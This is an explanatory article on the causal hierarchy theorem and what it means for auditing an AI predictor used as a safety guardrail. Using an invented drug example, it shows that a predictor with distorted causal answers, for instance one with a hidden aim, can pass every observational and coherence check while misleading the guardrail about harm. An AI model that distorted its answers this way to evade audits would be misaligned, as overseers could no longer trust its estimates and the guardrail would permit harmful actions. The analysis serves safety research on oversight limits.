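# The causal hierarchy theorem and the distortions that observational checks cannot catch

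## What are observational, interventional and counterfactual questions?

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data about what people observe almost never settle what would happen if somebody acted. This matters when checking a predictor, an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and does nothing else. People can test a predictor on recorded facts, such as which patients took a drug and which of them lived. But they will often consult it about actions that nobody has taken yet, such as giving the drug to everyone. Good answers about the recorded cases do not guarantee good answers about those actions, even if people collect more records of the same kind.

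The gap matters for a proposal called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor with no goals of its own, which would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could be used as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acts, the predictor estimates the harm the action would cause, and the surrounding software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. Whether the patch will do damage is a question about an action, and the guardrail has to answer it before anyone has a record of the outcome.

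### An invented drug

The difference between questions about actions and questions about records is easier to state precisely in a small world where every such question has a definite answer. The usual way to describe such a world is a structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem is about SCMs, and Bengio and colleagues' safety argument is also based on them.

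An SCM has four parts:

- a set U of background variables, which stand for factors outside the model that nobody observes;
- a set V of variables that the model explains, and that people can observe;
- one equation for each variable in V, which gives its value from its direct causes in V and from some of the background variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

The background variables are the model's only source of randomness. Once their values are set, the equations determine every other variable in turn. (This requires that there be no causal loops, and Bareinboim and colleagues assume there are none.) Their medical example has three observable variables, each either 0 or 1: Z is hypertension, a symptom; X is treatment with a drug; and Y is survival. The disease, the drug and the numbers are made up.

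Four independent background factors drive the example. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease (U_r = 1, with probability 0.25). The other three factors, U_z, U_x and U_y, stand for whatever else affects the symptom, the prescription and survival, and they take the value 1 with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The equations are:

- Z = 1 if U_r = 1 and U_z = 1. Otherwise Z = 0.
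- X = 1 if Z = 1 and U_x = 1, or if Z = 0 and U_x = 0. Otherwise X = 0.
- Y = 1 if X = 1 and U_r = 1, or if X = 0 and U_r = 1 and U_y = 1, or if X = 0 and U_r = 0 and U_y = 0. Otherwise Y = 0.

Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and 95% of them do. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without it. Resistant patients always live if they take the drug, and 70% of them live if they don't. Patients without resistance always die if they take the drug, and 30% of them live if they don't.

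Bareinboim and colleagues list the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of four two-valued factors. These combinations describe four kinds of patient, grouped by how they would fare with the drug and without it. The last two columns below split each kind by what the doctors actually do.

| Kind of patient | With the drug | Without the drug | Share of all patients | Share who get the drug | Share who do not |
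|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant, U_y = 1 | lives | lives | 0.175 | 0.1505 | 0.0245 |
| Resistant, U_y = 0 | lives | dies | 0.075 | 0.0645 | 0.0105 |
| Not resistant, U_y = 0 | dies | lives | 0.225 | 0.0225 | 0.2025 |
| Not resistant, U_y = 1 | dies | dies | 0.525 | 0.0525 | 0.4725 |
| All | | | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

No hospital could build this table from its files. They record whether a patient had hypertension, took the drug and lived, but not whether the patient had resistance or what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice.

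### One answer at each layer

Pearl sorted questions about such a world into three layers, which he also called the rungs of a ladder of causation. **Observational** questions, at layer 1, are about what someone would see by watching without interfering. In an SCM, the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of all the background combinations that produce it.

Doctors in the example give the drug to a share P(X=1) = 0.29 of patients. The treated patients who live come from the two resistant rows of the table, so P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.1505 + 0.0645 = 0.215. Survival among the treated is therefore

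P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.215 / 0.29 = 0.741.

Among the untreated, the survivors are P(X=0, Y=1) = 0.0245 + 0.2025 = 0.227 of all patients and the dead are P(X=0, Y=0) = 0.0105 + 0.4725 = 0.483. Survival without the drug is then

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.227 / 0.71 = 0.320.

In the hospital's files, 74% of the treated live, against 32% of the untreated, and a reader might well conclude that the drug saves lives. Most machine learning also takes place at this observational layer. Bareinboim and colleagues put supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict recorded data, here.

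**Interventional** questions, at layer 2, are about what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. Such an intervention is written do(x). To work out the effect of do(X=1), we replace the equation for X with X = 1 and leave the other equations and the background probabilities unchanged. We then add up probabilities as before. In the example, do(X=1) represents a health official ordering the drug for every patient, with or without hypertension.

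Under that order it no longer matters whom the doctors would have chosen, so the last two columns of the table drop out. The patients who live are the two resistant kinds:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.25.

If the official instead withholds the drug from everyone, the survivors are the patients in the first and third rows:

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.175 + 0.225 = 0.40.

Giving the drug to everyone rather than to no one lowers survival by 15 percentage points, even though the drug looked very good in the files. Out of every 100 patients, it saves 7.5 (the resistant ones who would have died without it) and kills 22.5.

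The files are misleading because of who gets the drug. Doctors prescribe it for hypertension, which occurs only in resistant patients, so about 74% of the treated are resistant, compared with about 5% of the untreated. Comparing the two groups therefore mostly means comparing resistant people with other people. The figure of 0.741 is the right one for an insurer who wants to know how likely a patient on the drug is to live, but the wrong one for the official's decision.

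A simpler example from the same chapter shows the difference between seeing and doing. Someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice came up 1, so the difference must be 0. Now suppose the person announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The announcement doesn't affect the dice, so the probability that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6.

Confusing the two layers can reverse a guardrail's decision. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and blocks the action when the excess passes a threshold. Suppose the harm is death, the action is treating everyone, and the alternative is treating no one. The true probability of death is 0.75 with the drug and 0.60 without it, so the action doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3. A guardrail that used the observational figures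 would find odds of about 0.35 with the drug and 2.13 without it. It would calculate that treating everyone cuts the odds of death by a factor of six, and would allow it.

**Counterfactual** questions, at layer 3, are about what would have happened under different circumstances, given what did happen. An example is whether the patients who went untreated and died would have lived if a doctor had given them the drug. Answering this requires two versions of the model. The original equations pick out the patients who went untreated and died, and the equations with X set to 1 determine whether those patients would have lived with the drug. Both versions must use the same values of the background variables, because those values are what make it the same patient.

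The table already holds both fates. The untreated dead make up 0.483 of all patients, and the only ones among them whom the drug would have saved are the 0.0105 in the second row. Writing Y with the subscript X=1 for survival had the patient taken the drug,

P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X=0, Y=0) = 0.0105 / 0.483 = 0.022.

So treatment would have saved about 2.2% of them. A family that blamed a death on the doctor's failure to prescribe would nearly always be wrong. For the untreated patients who survived, the matching question is whether they would still have survived with the drug:

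P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X=0, Y=1) = 0.0245 / 0.227 = 0.108.

About 10.8% of the untreated survivors would also have lived with the drug, and it would have killed the rest. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors in the example knew what they were doing, and the overall survival rate supports this. Under the doctors' own choices, 44.2% of patients live (0.215 + 0.227), more than if everyone or no one were treated.

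An interventional question is about a whole population or the next case, while a counterfactual question is about a case whose outcome is already known, and its answer depends partly on that outcome. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a treatment that somebody did not get. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As an intervention, calling heads rather than tails makes no difference to your chance of winning, since either call wins half the time. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

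Some scholars doubt that all of these questions make sense. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge the philosopher Tim Maudlin's doubts about layer 2 and the statistician Philip Dawid's about layer 3, and Wang and colleagues describe an approach of Dawid's that handles decisions and their consequences without counterfactuals. The doubt about layer 3 has some merit, because nobody can rerun a dead patient's illness with the other treatment. Within an SCM, however, every question at all three layers has an exact answer, and the doubters object to treating the world as an SCM. The theorem and the safety argument for Scientist AI both assume that the world can be treated as one.

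### What it takes to check an answer

The arithmetic above used the equations, which hardly anyone has in practice. People have data and some assumptions about how the world works, and usually many different SCMs fit both. A query, a single question for a predictor, is *identified* when every SCM that fits the data and assumptions implies the same answer. Bareinboim and colleagues define the term for assumptions expressed as a causal diagram, a graph of which variables may directly affect which, and which may share unobserved causes.

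Survival among the treated is identified from the hospital's files without any assumptions, because an SCM that gave any figure other than 0.741 would not fit the files. Survival under do(X=1) is identified only with further assumptions, such as that treatment comes before the outcome and that nothing influences both who gets the drug and who lives. In every SCM that fits the files and meets those conditions, survival under do(X=1) equals survival among the treated, which is 0.741. That answer is badly wrong, because resistance influences both treatment and survival. Whether a query is identified depends on how many SCMs the assumptions rule out, and the true SCM can be one of them.

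Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its starting beliefs, the kinds of model it considers and its data, and never on what the answers might bring about. An honest predictor can still be mistaken, for instance when the data are thin, so falsehood is too crude a standard for calling an answer bad. A *distortion* is a systematic departure from the answers that an honest predictor would give with the same evidence. For example, if the evidence includes everything in the table above, the honest answer for do(X=1) is 0.25, and a predictor that regularly answers 0.60 is distorted. If the evidence were the hospital's files alone, 0.60 might be a fair guess. A distortion can come from a hidden aim or from a flaw in training that slightly lowers every estimate of harm.

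The *auditor* is whoever tests the predictor. How much an auditor can find out depends on the available data, the assumptions the auditor is willing to make, and the auditor's access to the predictor, so any claim about what an audit would catch has to state all three. Here, the auditor has the files of 10,000 patients, which record hypertension, treatment and survival for each, and can ask the predictor any question and read its answers.

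The auditor can run a *data check*, which compares the predictor's answers with recorded observations. The files will contain about 2,900 treated patients, of whom about 2,150 survived. If the predictor gives a survival rate of 0.60 among treated patients, the auditor will notice, because 0.60 is 14 percentage points below 0.741 and the sampling error in a group of that size is under one point.

The auditor can't compare the predictor's answer about survival under do(X=1) with the files, since no official ever gave the order. The auditor can still run a *coherence check*, which compares the predictor's answers with one another under the rules of probability and of causal models. Data checks and coherence checks are both *consistency checks*. Bengio and colleagues recommend similar tests for their own predictor, such as whether its answers stay the same when statements are paraphrased or translated,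 and whether they respect entailment and contradiction between statements.

In the drug example, an order to treat everyone changes nothing for the patients who would have taken the drug anyway. Wang and colleagues write this rule as Y = Y(a) if A = a, meaning that a patient who receives treatment a has the outcome that he or she would have under treatment a. The patients who took the drug and lived, 0.215 of the total, would therefore also live under do(X=1), so overall survival under the order must be at least 0.215. If a predictor gives 0.215 for the share of patients who take the drug and live, but 0.15 for the share who would live if everyone took it, the two values are inconsistent, and the auditor can tell without treating any patients. However, this check would not catch a predictor that gives 0.60 for the second share, even though the true value is 0.25.

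## What does the causal hierarchy theorem say, and why is it true?

Many SCMs besides the invented one fit the hospital's files, and they predict different results from treating everyone. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that this situation is nearly universal, and its proof consists largely of methods for building these alternative SCMs.

### Agreement and collapse

Two SCMs with the same observable variables *agree* at a layer if every query at that layer has the same answer in both. If they agree at layer 1, they are *observationally equivalent*. Every combination of recorded values has the same probability in both, so no number of patient files could distinguish them. If they agree at layer 2, the probabilities also match under every intervention, including those that set several variables at once. At layer 3, the probabilities must match for combinations of outcomes under different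 interventions, such as the share of patients who would live with the drug and die without it. SCMs that agree at one layer also agree at the layers below it, because passive observation is an intervention that sets nothing.

Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one, relative to the true SCM M*, if every SCM that agrees with M* at the lower layer also agrees with it at the higher layer. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, an analyst could correctly calculate the effect of any action using any SCM that fits the observational data, even one with the wrong equations. If layer 3 collapsed to layer 2, controlled experiments would settle every question about what would have happened otherwise. A single SCM is enough to rule out a collapse if it agrees with M* at the lower layer but differs from it on at least one query at the higher layer.

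Informally, the theorem is that the layers almost never collapse. Formally, the SCMs in which any collapse occurs form a set of Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A diagonal line across a square contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a dart thrown at random at the square has zero probability of landing exactly on the line. Similarly, there can be infinitely many SCMs with a collapse, but an SCM chosen at random has zero probability of being one of them.

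This comparison requires treating SCMs as points in a space. Bareinboim and colleagues treat SCMs that agree at layer 3 as the same, since they give the same answer to every query. Each SCM then reduces to a finite list of probabilities. Suppose the only variables are whether a patient gets a treatment and whether the patient later lives. Then eight probabilities determine every answer at all three layers, one for each combination of three facts: whether the patient gets the treatment, whether the patient would live with it, and whether the patient would live without it. These probabilities add up to 1, so each SCM is a point in a seven-dimensional region, and the measure of a set of SCMs is a kind of volume. The exact choice of volume doesn't matter much, because an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space has zero probability of having a collapse.

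The theorem makes few assumptions. It requires finitely many observable variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. It allows background variables to influence several observable variables at once. The theorem concerns exact probabilities rather than samples, so the gap between the layers would remain even with infinitely many records and unlimited computing power.

### Why records never settle every question about actions

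For layers 1 and 2, the theorem holds without the word "almost". Whatever the true SCM is, another SCM fits the same records but predicts a different result for some action.

If interventions have effects in the true SCM, the rival can be one in which they have none. It has a single background variable, whose value determines a patient's whole record of hypertension, treatment and survival. The frequencies of the records match those in the true SCM, but no observable variable affects any other. All the correlations come from the common background cause, so setting one variable from outside leaves the rest unchanged.

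Bareinboim and colleagues build a similar rival for the invented drug. They keep the four background factors and rewrite the equation for survival so that it depends on those factors but not on X. Every combination of factors still gives the same record as before. (This apparently requires changing U_r = 1 to U_r = 0 in the last term of their printed equation.) In the rival SCM, the drug does nothing, and doctors tend to give it to people who were going to live anyway.

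| Query | Original SCM | Rival in which the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among the treated, P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Survival among the untreated, P(Y=1 \| X=0) | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Survival if everyone is treated, P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.25 | 0.442 |
| Survival if no one is treated, P(Y=1 \| do(X=0)) | 0.40 | 0.442 |

The chapter describes this rival as one in which P(Y | X) = P(Y | do(X)), which would put 0.741 and 0.320 in the last two rows. This looks like a slip, since if the drug does nothing, survival under either order equals overall survival, P(Y=1) = 0.442. The argument still works because 0.442 differs from both 0.25 and 0.40.

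If interventions have no effects in the true SCM, the rival needs an effect that never shows up in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two fair coins, U₁ and U₂. In the true SCM, the first coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment (X = U₁) and the second decides whether the patient recovers (Y = U₂). The treatment does nothing, and each of the four possible records has probability 1/4. The rival uses the same coins with different equations:

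- X = 1 if U₁ = U₂. Otherwise X = 0.
- Y = 1 if U₁ = 1, or if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. Otherwise Y = 0.

| U₁, U₂ | True SCM: X, Y | True SCM: Y under do(X=1) | Rival: X, Y | Rival: Y under do(X=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The rival also gives each of the four records a probability of 1/4, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 1/2 in the true SCM and 3/4 in the rival. The difference comes entirely from the second row. The rival's equation for Y has a special case for treated patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. Without an intervention, only patients whose coins match get the treatment, so the special case has no effect until somebody intervenes.

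Records alone can never determine an SCM, because an SCM has to specify what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment, and the records don't constrain that.

The two dice from the previous section, with their reported sum and difference, show that a rival SCM can be very ordinary. One SCM adds the dice to get the sum. Another doubles the first die and subtracts the difference, which gives the same number when nobody intervenes. If someone intervenes to set the difference to 0, the sum is still 10 with probability 1/12 in the first SCM. In the second, the sum becomes twice the first die, so it is 10 with probability 1/6.

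### Why experiments almost never settle every counterfactual

Suppose researchers run a large randomized trial of the coin-flip treatment. Half the patients in each group recover, so the treatment makes no difference to the recovery rate. One treated patient dies, and the family asks whether the treatment was to blame.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a second rival, in which the first coin again decides who gets the treatment, so X = U₁. Treated patients now recover if the second coin gives U₂ = 1, and untreated patients recover if it gives U₂ = 0.

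| U₁, U₂ | True SCM: X, Y | True SCM: Y without / with treatment | Second rival: X, Y | Second rival: Y without / with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1, 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 / 1 | 1, 1 | 0 / 1 |

The treatment changes no patient's outcome in the true SCM, but it changes every patient's outcome in the rival, where half the patients recover only if they are treated and the other half recover only if they are not. These benefits and harms cancel out, so both SCMs predict a recovery rate of 1/2 in each group of the trial. They also agree on every other experiment. The dead patient is in the third row, where U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0. The probability that this patient would have recovered without treatment is 0 in the true SCM and 1 in the rival, and the family could not learn from any trial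 which is right.

The exact cancellation makes this example look contrived, so the general proof uses a method that works for nearly any SCM. The method takes two background states that lead to different outcomes under some intervention and swaps those outcomes in a small share of the population. This keeps the totals under each intervention the same but changes how outcomes are paired within individual patients.

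The same method works for the invented drug. Untreated patients without hypertension make up about 69% of all patients. Some of them would live with or without the drug, and others would die either way. We can take 0.7% of the whole population from each group and swap what would happen to them if they took the drug.

| With the drug | Without the drug | Share of all patients, original SCM | Share of all patients, after the swap |
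|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 0.007875 | 0.000875 |
| lives | dies | 0.003375 | 0.010375 |
| dies | lives | 0.2025 | 0.2095 |
| dies | dies | 0.4725 | 0.4655 |

None of these patients took the drug, so their files don't change. If everyone took it, one group would lose exactly as many survivors as the other gained, and survival would still be 0.25. Interventions on hypertension don't reveal the swap either, because doctors would give the drug to everyone in the table if they had hypertension. The new SCM therefore agrees with the original at layers 1 and 2. Yet the share of the untreated dead whom the drug would have saved rises from 2.2% to 3.6% (0.0175 / 0.483). Bareinboim and colleagues make a similar change to the same SCM. They move a probability of 0.005 in each of two background states, which raises the share of patients who would survive whether or not someone induced hypertension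 from 0.175 to 0.180.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) state the condition that ensures there is something to swap, for an SCM in which nothing observable influences the treatment. Among untreated people, some but not all must have the good outcome, and some but not all must be people who would have had it with the treatment. The condition fails only if one of these shares is exactly zero or one. The SCMs that satisfy such an exact equality form a thin slice of the space of SCMs, like the diagonal of the square, so the SCMs with a collapse have measure zero.

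### Exceptions

Bareinboim and colleagues give a simple example in which layer 3 collapses to layer 2. X is a fair coin flip and Y always equals X, like a lamp that always follows its switch. In experiments, turning the switch on always lights the lamp, and turning it off always darkens it. Any SCM that agrees with these results must make the lamp follow the switch in every background state with positive probability. This fixes the counterfactuals, so if the switch is on and the lamp is lit, the lamp would have been dark with the switch off. Ibeling and Icard point out that the same collapse happens in any fully deterministic SCM with finitely many variables.

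Even here, layer 2 does not collapse to layer 1. Someone who only watched the switch and the lamp would see them match every time, but a hidden timer controlling both would produce the same records. If the timer were the cause, turning the switch on by hand would not affect the lamp.

A small amount of noise can also undo the collapse. Suppose that the lamp does the wrong thing 1% of the time, whichever way the switch is set. The wiring might be reversed 1% of the time, or the lamp might be stuck off 1% of the time and stuck on another 1% of the time. Both explanations fit every observation and every experiment equally well. But suppose the switch was on and the lamp was dark. If the wiring was reversed, turning the switch off would certainly have lit the lamp. If the lamp was stuck off, it would certainly have stayed dark. So for the cases in which the lamp failed, we can learn nothing from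 observations and experiments about whether flipping the switch would have lit it.

The exceptions have measure zero in the space of all possible SCMs, but this isn't an estimate of how common they are among real systems. Real systems aren't drawn at random from that space, and engineers try hard to build machines that behave deterministically. Such systems are rare in medicine and social policy. Researchers can also assume that the equations have a special form. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) studies two such classes of SCM, bijective and triangular monotonic, in which the assumptions determine the answers to counterfactual questions.

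### Can data show that a collapse has occurred?

Ibeling and Icard use a topological version of the theorem to prove that an auditor cannot confirm from data that they are dealing with one of the exceptions. Topology deals with nearness without needing a notion of volume, so this version avoids the objection that measure zero depends on the choice of measure. In their setting, two SCMs are near each other at a layer if they give similar probabilities at that layer.

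They show that the cases in which layer 3 collapses to layer 2 form a *meager* set. Such a set consists of countably many pieces, and for each piece, every region of the space contains a smaller region that the piece misses entirely. Their result also covers some SCMs with infinitely many variables, and it holds even if the variables' order in time is known.

The link with data comes from a definition of what it means to verify a hypothesis statistically. A hypothesis is verifiable if there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions:

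- If the hypothesis is false, the probability that a test wrongly accepts it never exceeds some fixed bound.
- If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the tests accept it approaches 1 as the data grow.

This standard is fairly lenient, since it doesn't require the tests ever to refute a false hypothesis, and Ibeling and Icard also let the tester take a sample from every conceivable experiment at every step. Even so, a hypothesis can meet the standard only if, whenever it is true, it would remain true under any small enough change in the probabilities. No meager set contains a whole region of neighbouring cases, so no test can verify that the true SCM is one where the hierarchy collapses. Ibeling and Icard conclude that if an assumption is strong enough to justify answering arbitrary counterfactual questions from observations and experiments, it can't be statistically verified.

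For example, suppose the lamp has followed its switch a million times without a fault. This record fits both the hypothesis that it always follows the switch and a failure rate of one in a billion, but the collapse requires a rate of exactly zero. More trials can lower the highest plausible failure rate, but never to zero, while a single failure would refute the hypothesis. An auditor who needs an assumption this strong can therefore test it and may find it false, but any reason to believe it must come from outside statistics, such as from knowledge of how the lamp is wired.

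### A language model's own text

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes a case in which all three layers seem to coincide. The case is the text that a language model generates in response to a prompt. Suppose somebody asks a model for its favourite colour and it answers "Blue". What might it have answered if the question had been about food? According to Beckers, we can find out by simply asking the second question now. The distribution of answers that the model would have given is the same as the distribution of answers that it does give:

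P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

Here x and y are the actual prompt and output, x* is the other prompt, and y* is a possible output for it.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a distribution that depends on the prompt and all the tokens so far. The prompt is the *root variable*, meaning that nothing else in the causal model influences it. Observing a prompt and setting it therefore give the same distribution over outputs, so layers 1 and 2 coincide. A different prompt also changes the conditions under which every later token is drawn. Beckers treats each draw as truly random, so the actual draws carry no information about what the draws would have been under those other conditions. Layer 3 therefore coincides with layers 1 and 2.

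Beckers describes this as a strong instance of collapse, but it isn't a general way around the theorem, partly because it relies on a different kind of causal model. Beckers puts the randomness in the mechanisms instead of the background variables and adds a rule for what happens to it in counterfactual cases. He shows with a small example that if we model the same language model as an SCM, the counterfactual answers are undetermined again.

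Suppose a model answers "yes" to one prompt with probability 0.3 and to another with probability 0.5. It has just answered "yes" to the first, and we want the probability that it would have answered "no" to the second. In one SCM, the background states that give "yes" to the first prompt all give "no" to the second, so the probability is 1. In another, those states give "yes" to both prompts, so the probability is 0. Both SCMs fit the observed probabilities. Beckers's rule gives 0.5. He argues that his rule matches what people intend when they treat a language model's sampling as random. That seems reasonable, but it is a choice of interpretation that nobody could establish from the outputs.

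The result also covers only changes to the prompt. Beckers notes that it fails for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which each state depends only on the previous state and action. After a different first step, such a process can return to a state it also passed through in reality. What actually happened next is then informative about what would have happened.

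A more basic limitation for checking a predictor is that Beckers's result is about what a language model would write. If somebody asks a language model how many patients would live if everyone took the drug, the result can help work out how the reply would have changed if the question had been worded differently. But whether the reply is correct depends on the patients and the drug, and the causal hierarchy theorem still applies to them.

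### What the theorem leaves possible

If a layer doesn't collapse, at least one query at that layer is open, but others may still have definite answers. In the drug example, layer 3 does not collapse to layer 2, yet the files and a trial together answer a counterfactual question: what share of the patients who took the drug would have lived without it. The trial would show that 0.40 of all patients live if nobody gets the drug. The files show that 0.227 of all patients go untreated and live, and these patients would also live if nobody got the drug. The remaining 0.173 must be people who actually took it. Since 0.29 of all patients took the drug, the answer is 0.173 / 0.29 = 0.597, and every SCM that agrees with the original at layers 1 and 2 gives the same figure.

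Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, distinguish between counterfactual quantities that researchers could in principle sample in an experiment and those they could not. The first group includes the share of treated patients who would have lived without the drug, and the second includes the share of all patients who would live with the drug and die without it.

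Bareinboim and colleagues write that being able to answer the questions at one layer almost never guarantees being able to answer *all* the relevant questions at higher layers. They also summarize the theorem less carefully, writing that answering questions at one layer requires knowledge at that layer or higher. This summary can be read as a claim about each separate query, which would be too strong, as the figure of 0.597 shows.

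They also warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. Under the theorem, every SCM with the same observable variables counts as a rival, however implausible. People usually know something about how their data came about, and this can rule out many rivals. For instance, if doctors had assigned the drug by lottery, the SCM in which they pick out the patients who were going to live could be ruled out. Much of the research on causal inference is about which assumptions make a given query identified. The theorem also doesn't quantify how much the remaining rivals disagree. They may differ by a lot, as with 0.25 and 0.442 for survival if everyone takes the drug, or by an amount too small to affect any decision.

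## Can false causal answers pass every observational check?

Suppose a predictor takes all its answers from one rival SCM that is observationally equivalent to the true one. It will be right about everything in the hospital's files, and its answers will be consistent with one another. But it can still be badly wrong about what would happen if everyone took the drug.

### A predictor with the wrong model

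Survival under do(X=1) has two parts. One is the 0.215 of all patients who take the drug and live even without the order. The other comes from the 0.71 of patients who go untreated in the files, some share q of whom would survive if they took the drug. Therefore

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.215 + 0.71q.

The records determine the 0.215 and the 0.71, but not q, because q describes what would happen if the untreated patients took the drug, and none of them did. Any value of q from 0 to 1 is consistent with the records. Its true value is 0.035 / 0.71 = 0.049, which gives the correct answer of 0.25. If q were 0.9, the answer would be 0.854.

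It takes only a small change to the original equations to get an SCM in which q is 0.9. We keep the equations for hypertension and treatment, and add a fifth independent background factor, U_q, which is 1 with probability 0.9. Let T be the choice that the doctors would make if nobody intervened. T depends only on the background factors U_r, U_z and U_x, so the equation for survival can use it:

- If X = 1 and T = 0, then Y = U_q.
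- Otherwise, Y is the same as in the original SCM.

The first line applies only to patients who take the drug even though their doctors would not have prescribed it. Without an intervention there are no such patients, because X always equals T. Every combination of hypertension, treatment and survival therefore has the same probability as in the original SCM. Under do(X=1), the first line applies to 71% of patients, and 90% of those patients live.

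A predictor that takes its answers from this SCM passes every data check, however many files the auditor has. Recording more facts about each patient, such as age or blood type, wouldn't help, because the special case would still have no effect until somebody intervened.

The predictor also passes every coherence check, because the rules of probability and of causal models hold in every SCM, including this one. If the auditor asked what fraction of patients with hypertension would live if everyone took the drug, and what fraction of patients without hypertension would, the predictor would answer 0.990 and 0.812. Weighted by the sizes of the two groups, these average to 0.854, which matches the predictor's answer for all patients.

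A doctor might still doubt the second figure, because about 760 of the 10,000 patients in the files took the drug without having hypertension, and about 750 of those died. That is a good reason for doubt if the treated patients without hypertension were similar to the untreated ones. In the rival SCM they were not similar, because the doctors gave the drug to the patients it would fail to save. This is implausible, but it can't be ruled out from the files, and rejecting it requires an assumption about how doctors choose whom to treat.

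The error is large enough to mislead a guardrail. From survival probabilities of 0.854 if everyone takes the drug and 0.40 if no one does, the guardrail would calculate that treating everyone cuts the odds of death by a factor of nearly nine, when it actually doubles them. Training might never produce such a predictor, but consistency checks alone could not rule it out.

### Changing only one answer

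A more careless distortion would change the answer for do(X=1) to 0.854 and leave every other answer honest. The auditor can catch this, because the rules of causal models link that answer to answers at the other two layers. The survivors under do(X=1) consist of the treated patients who live, the untreated dead whom the drug would have saved, and the untreated survivors who would also have lived with the drug:

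P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(X=1, Y=1) + P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X=0, Y=0) × P(X=0, Y=0) + P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X=0, Y=1) × P(X=0, Y=1).

With the honest answers, this is

0.215 + 0.0217 × 0.483 + 0.1079 × 0.227 = 0.25.

A predictor that gives honest answers on the right-hand side and 0.854 on the left contradicts itself by 60 percentage points. The auditor could also find the contradiction without counterfactual questions, by asking separately about patients with and without hypertension.

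| Query | Honest answer | Only one answer changed | All answers from the rival SCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival among the treated | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Survival among the untreated | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Survival if everyone is treated | 0.25 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| The same, for patients without hypertension | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.812 |
| Survival if no one is treated | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
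| Untreated dead whom the drug would have saved | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.90 |
| Untreated survivors who would also have lived with the drug | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.90 |
| Survival if someone induces hypertension in everyone | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.871 |

(The honest answers here assume that the evidence includes the true equations.)

To keep the answer of 0.854 and pass the check, the predictor also has to change its two counterfactual answers. They don't both have to be 0.90, but they can't both be close to the truth. Even if it predicted that every untreated survivor would also have lived with the drug, it would have to predict that the drug would have saved at least 85% of the untreated dead, when the true figure is about 2%.

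A false answer therefore stays coherent only if the related answers are changed to fit it. This can help an auditor who has independent knowledge about one of them, for example from studying how the drug acts on the body. But once all the related answers fit the false one, they don't contradict one another, and coherence checks can't detect the error.

### Why more coherence checks would not help

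Even a larger or cleverer set of coherence checks would not expose the rival SCM, as work on the axioms of causal reasoning shows. Axioms are basic rules from which other rules follow. One axiom, which Bareinboim and colleagues call effectiveness, is that a variable takes the value someone sets it to. Another is that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. The equation linking the three layers follows from this second rule and the ordinary rules of probability.

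A set of axioms is *sound* if everything it implies is true in every SCM, and *complete* if it implies everything that is true in every SCM. In 1998, David Galles and Judea Pearl proved a completeness result for causal models whose variables have a fixed causal order. Joseph Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000) extended it to more kinds of model and to a richer language. Ibeling and Icard's *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) added probabilities and gave sound and complete axioms for each of the three layers.

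Completeness has a direct consequence for auditing. If a finite list of answers doesn't contradict the axioms, then some SCM gives exactly those answers. (An infinite list might be an exception, but no auditor can ask infinitely many questions.)

Ibeling and Icard's proof starts with complete descriptions of an individual case, each specifying the value every variable would take under every intervention. If the only variables are treatment and survival, and treatment comes first, these descriptions are the eight combinations from the previous section. Their probabilities determine every answer at all three layers, so a predictor's answers form a system of equations and inequalities with those probabilities as the unknowns.

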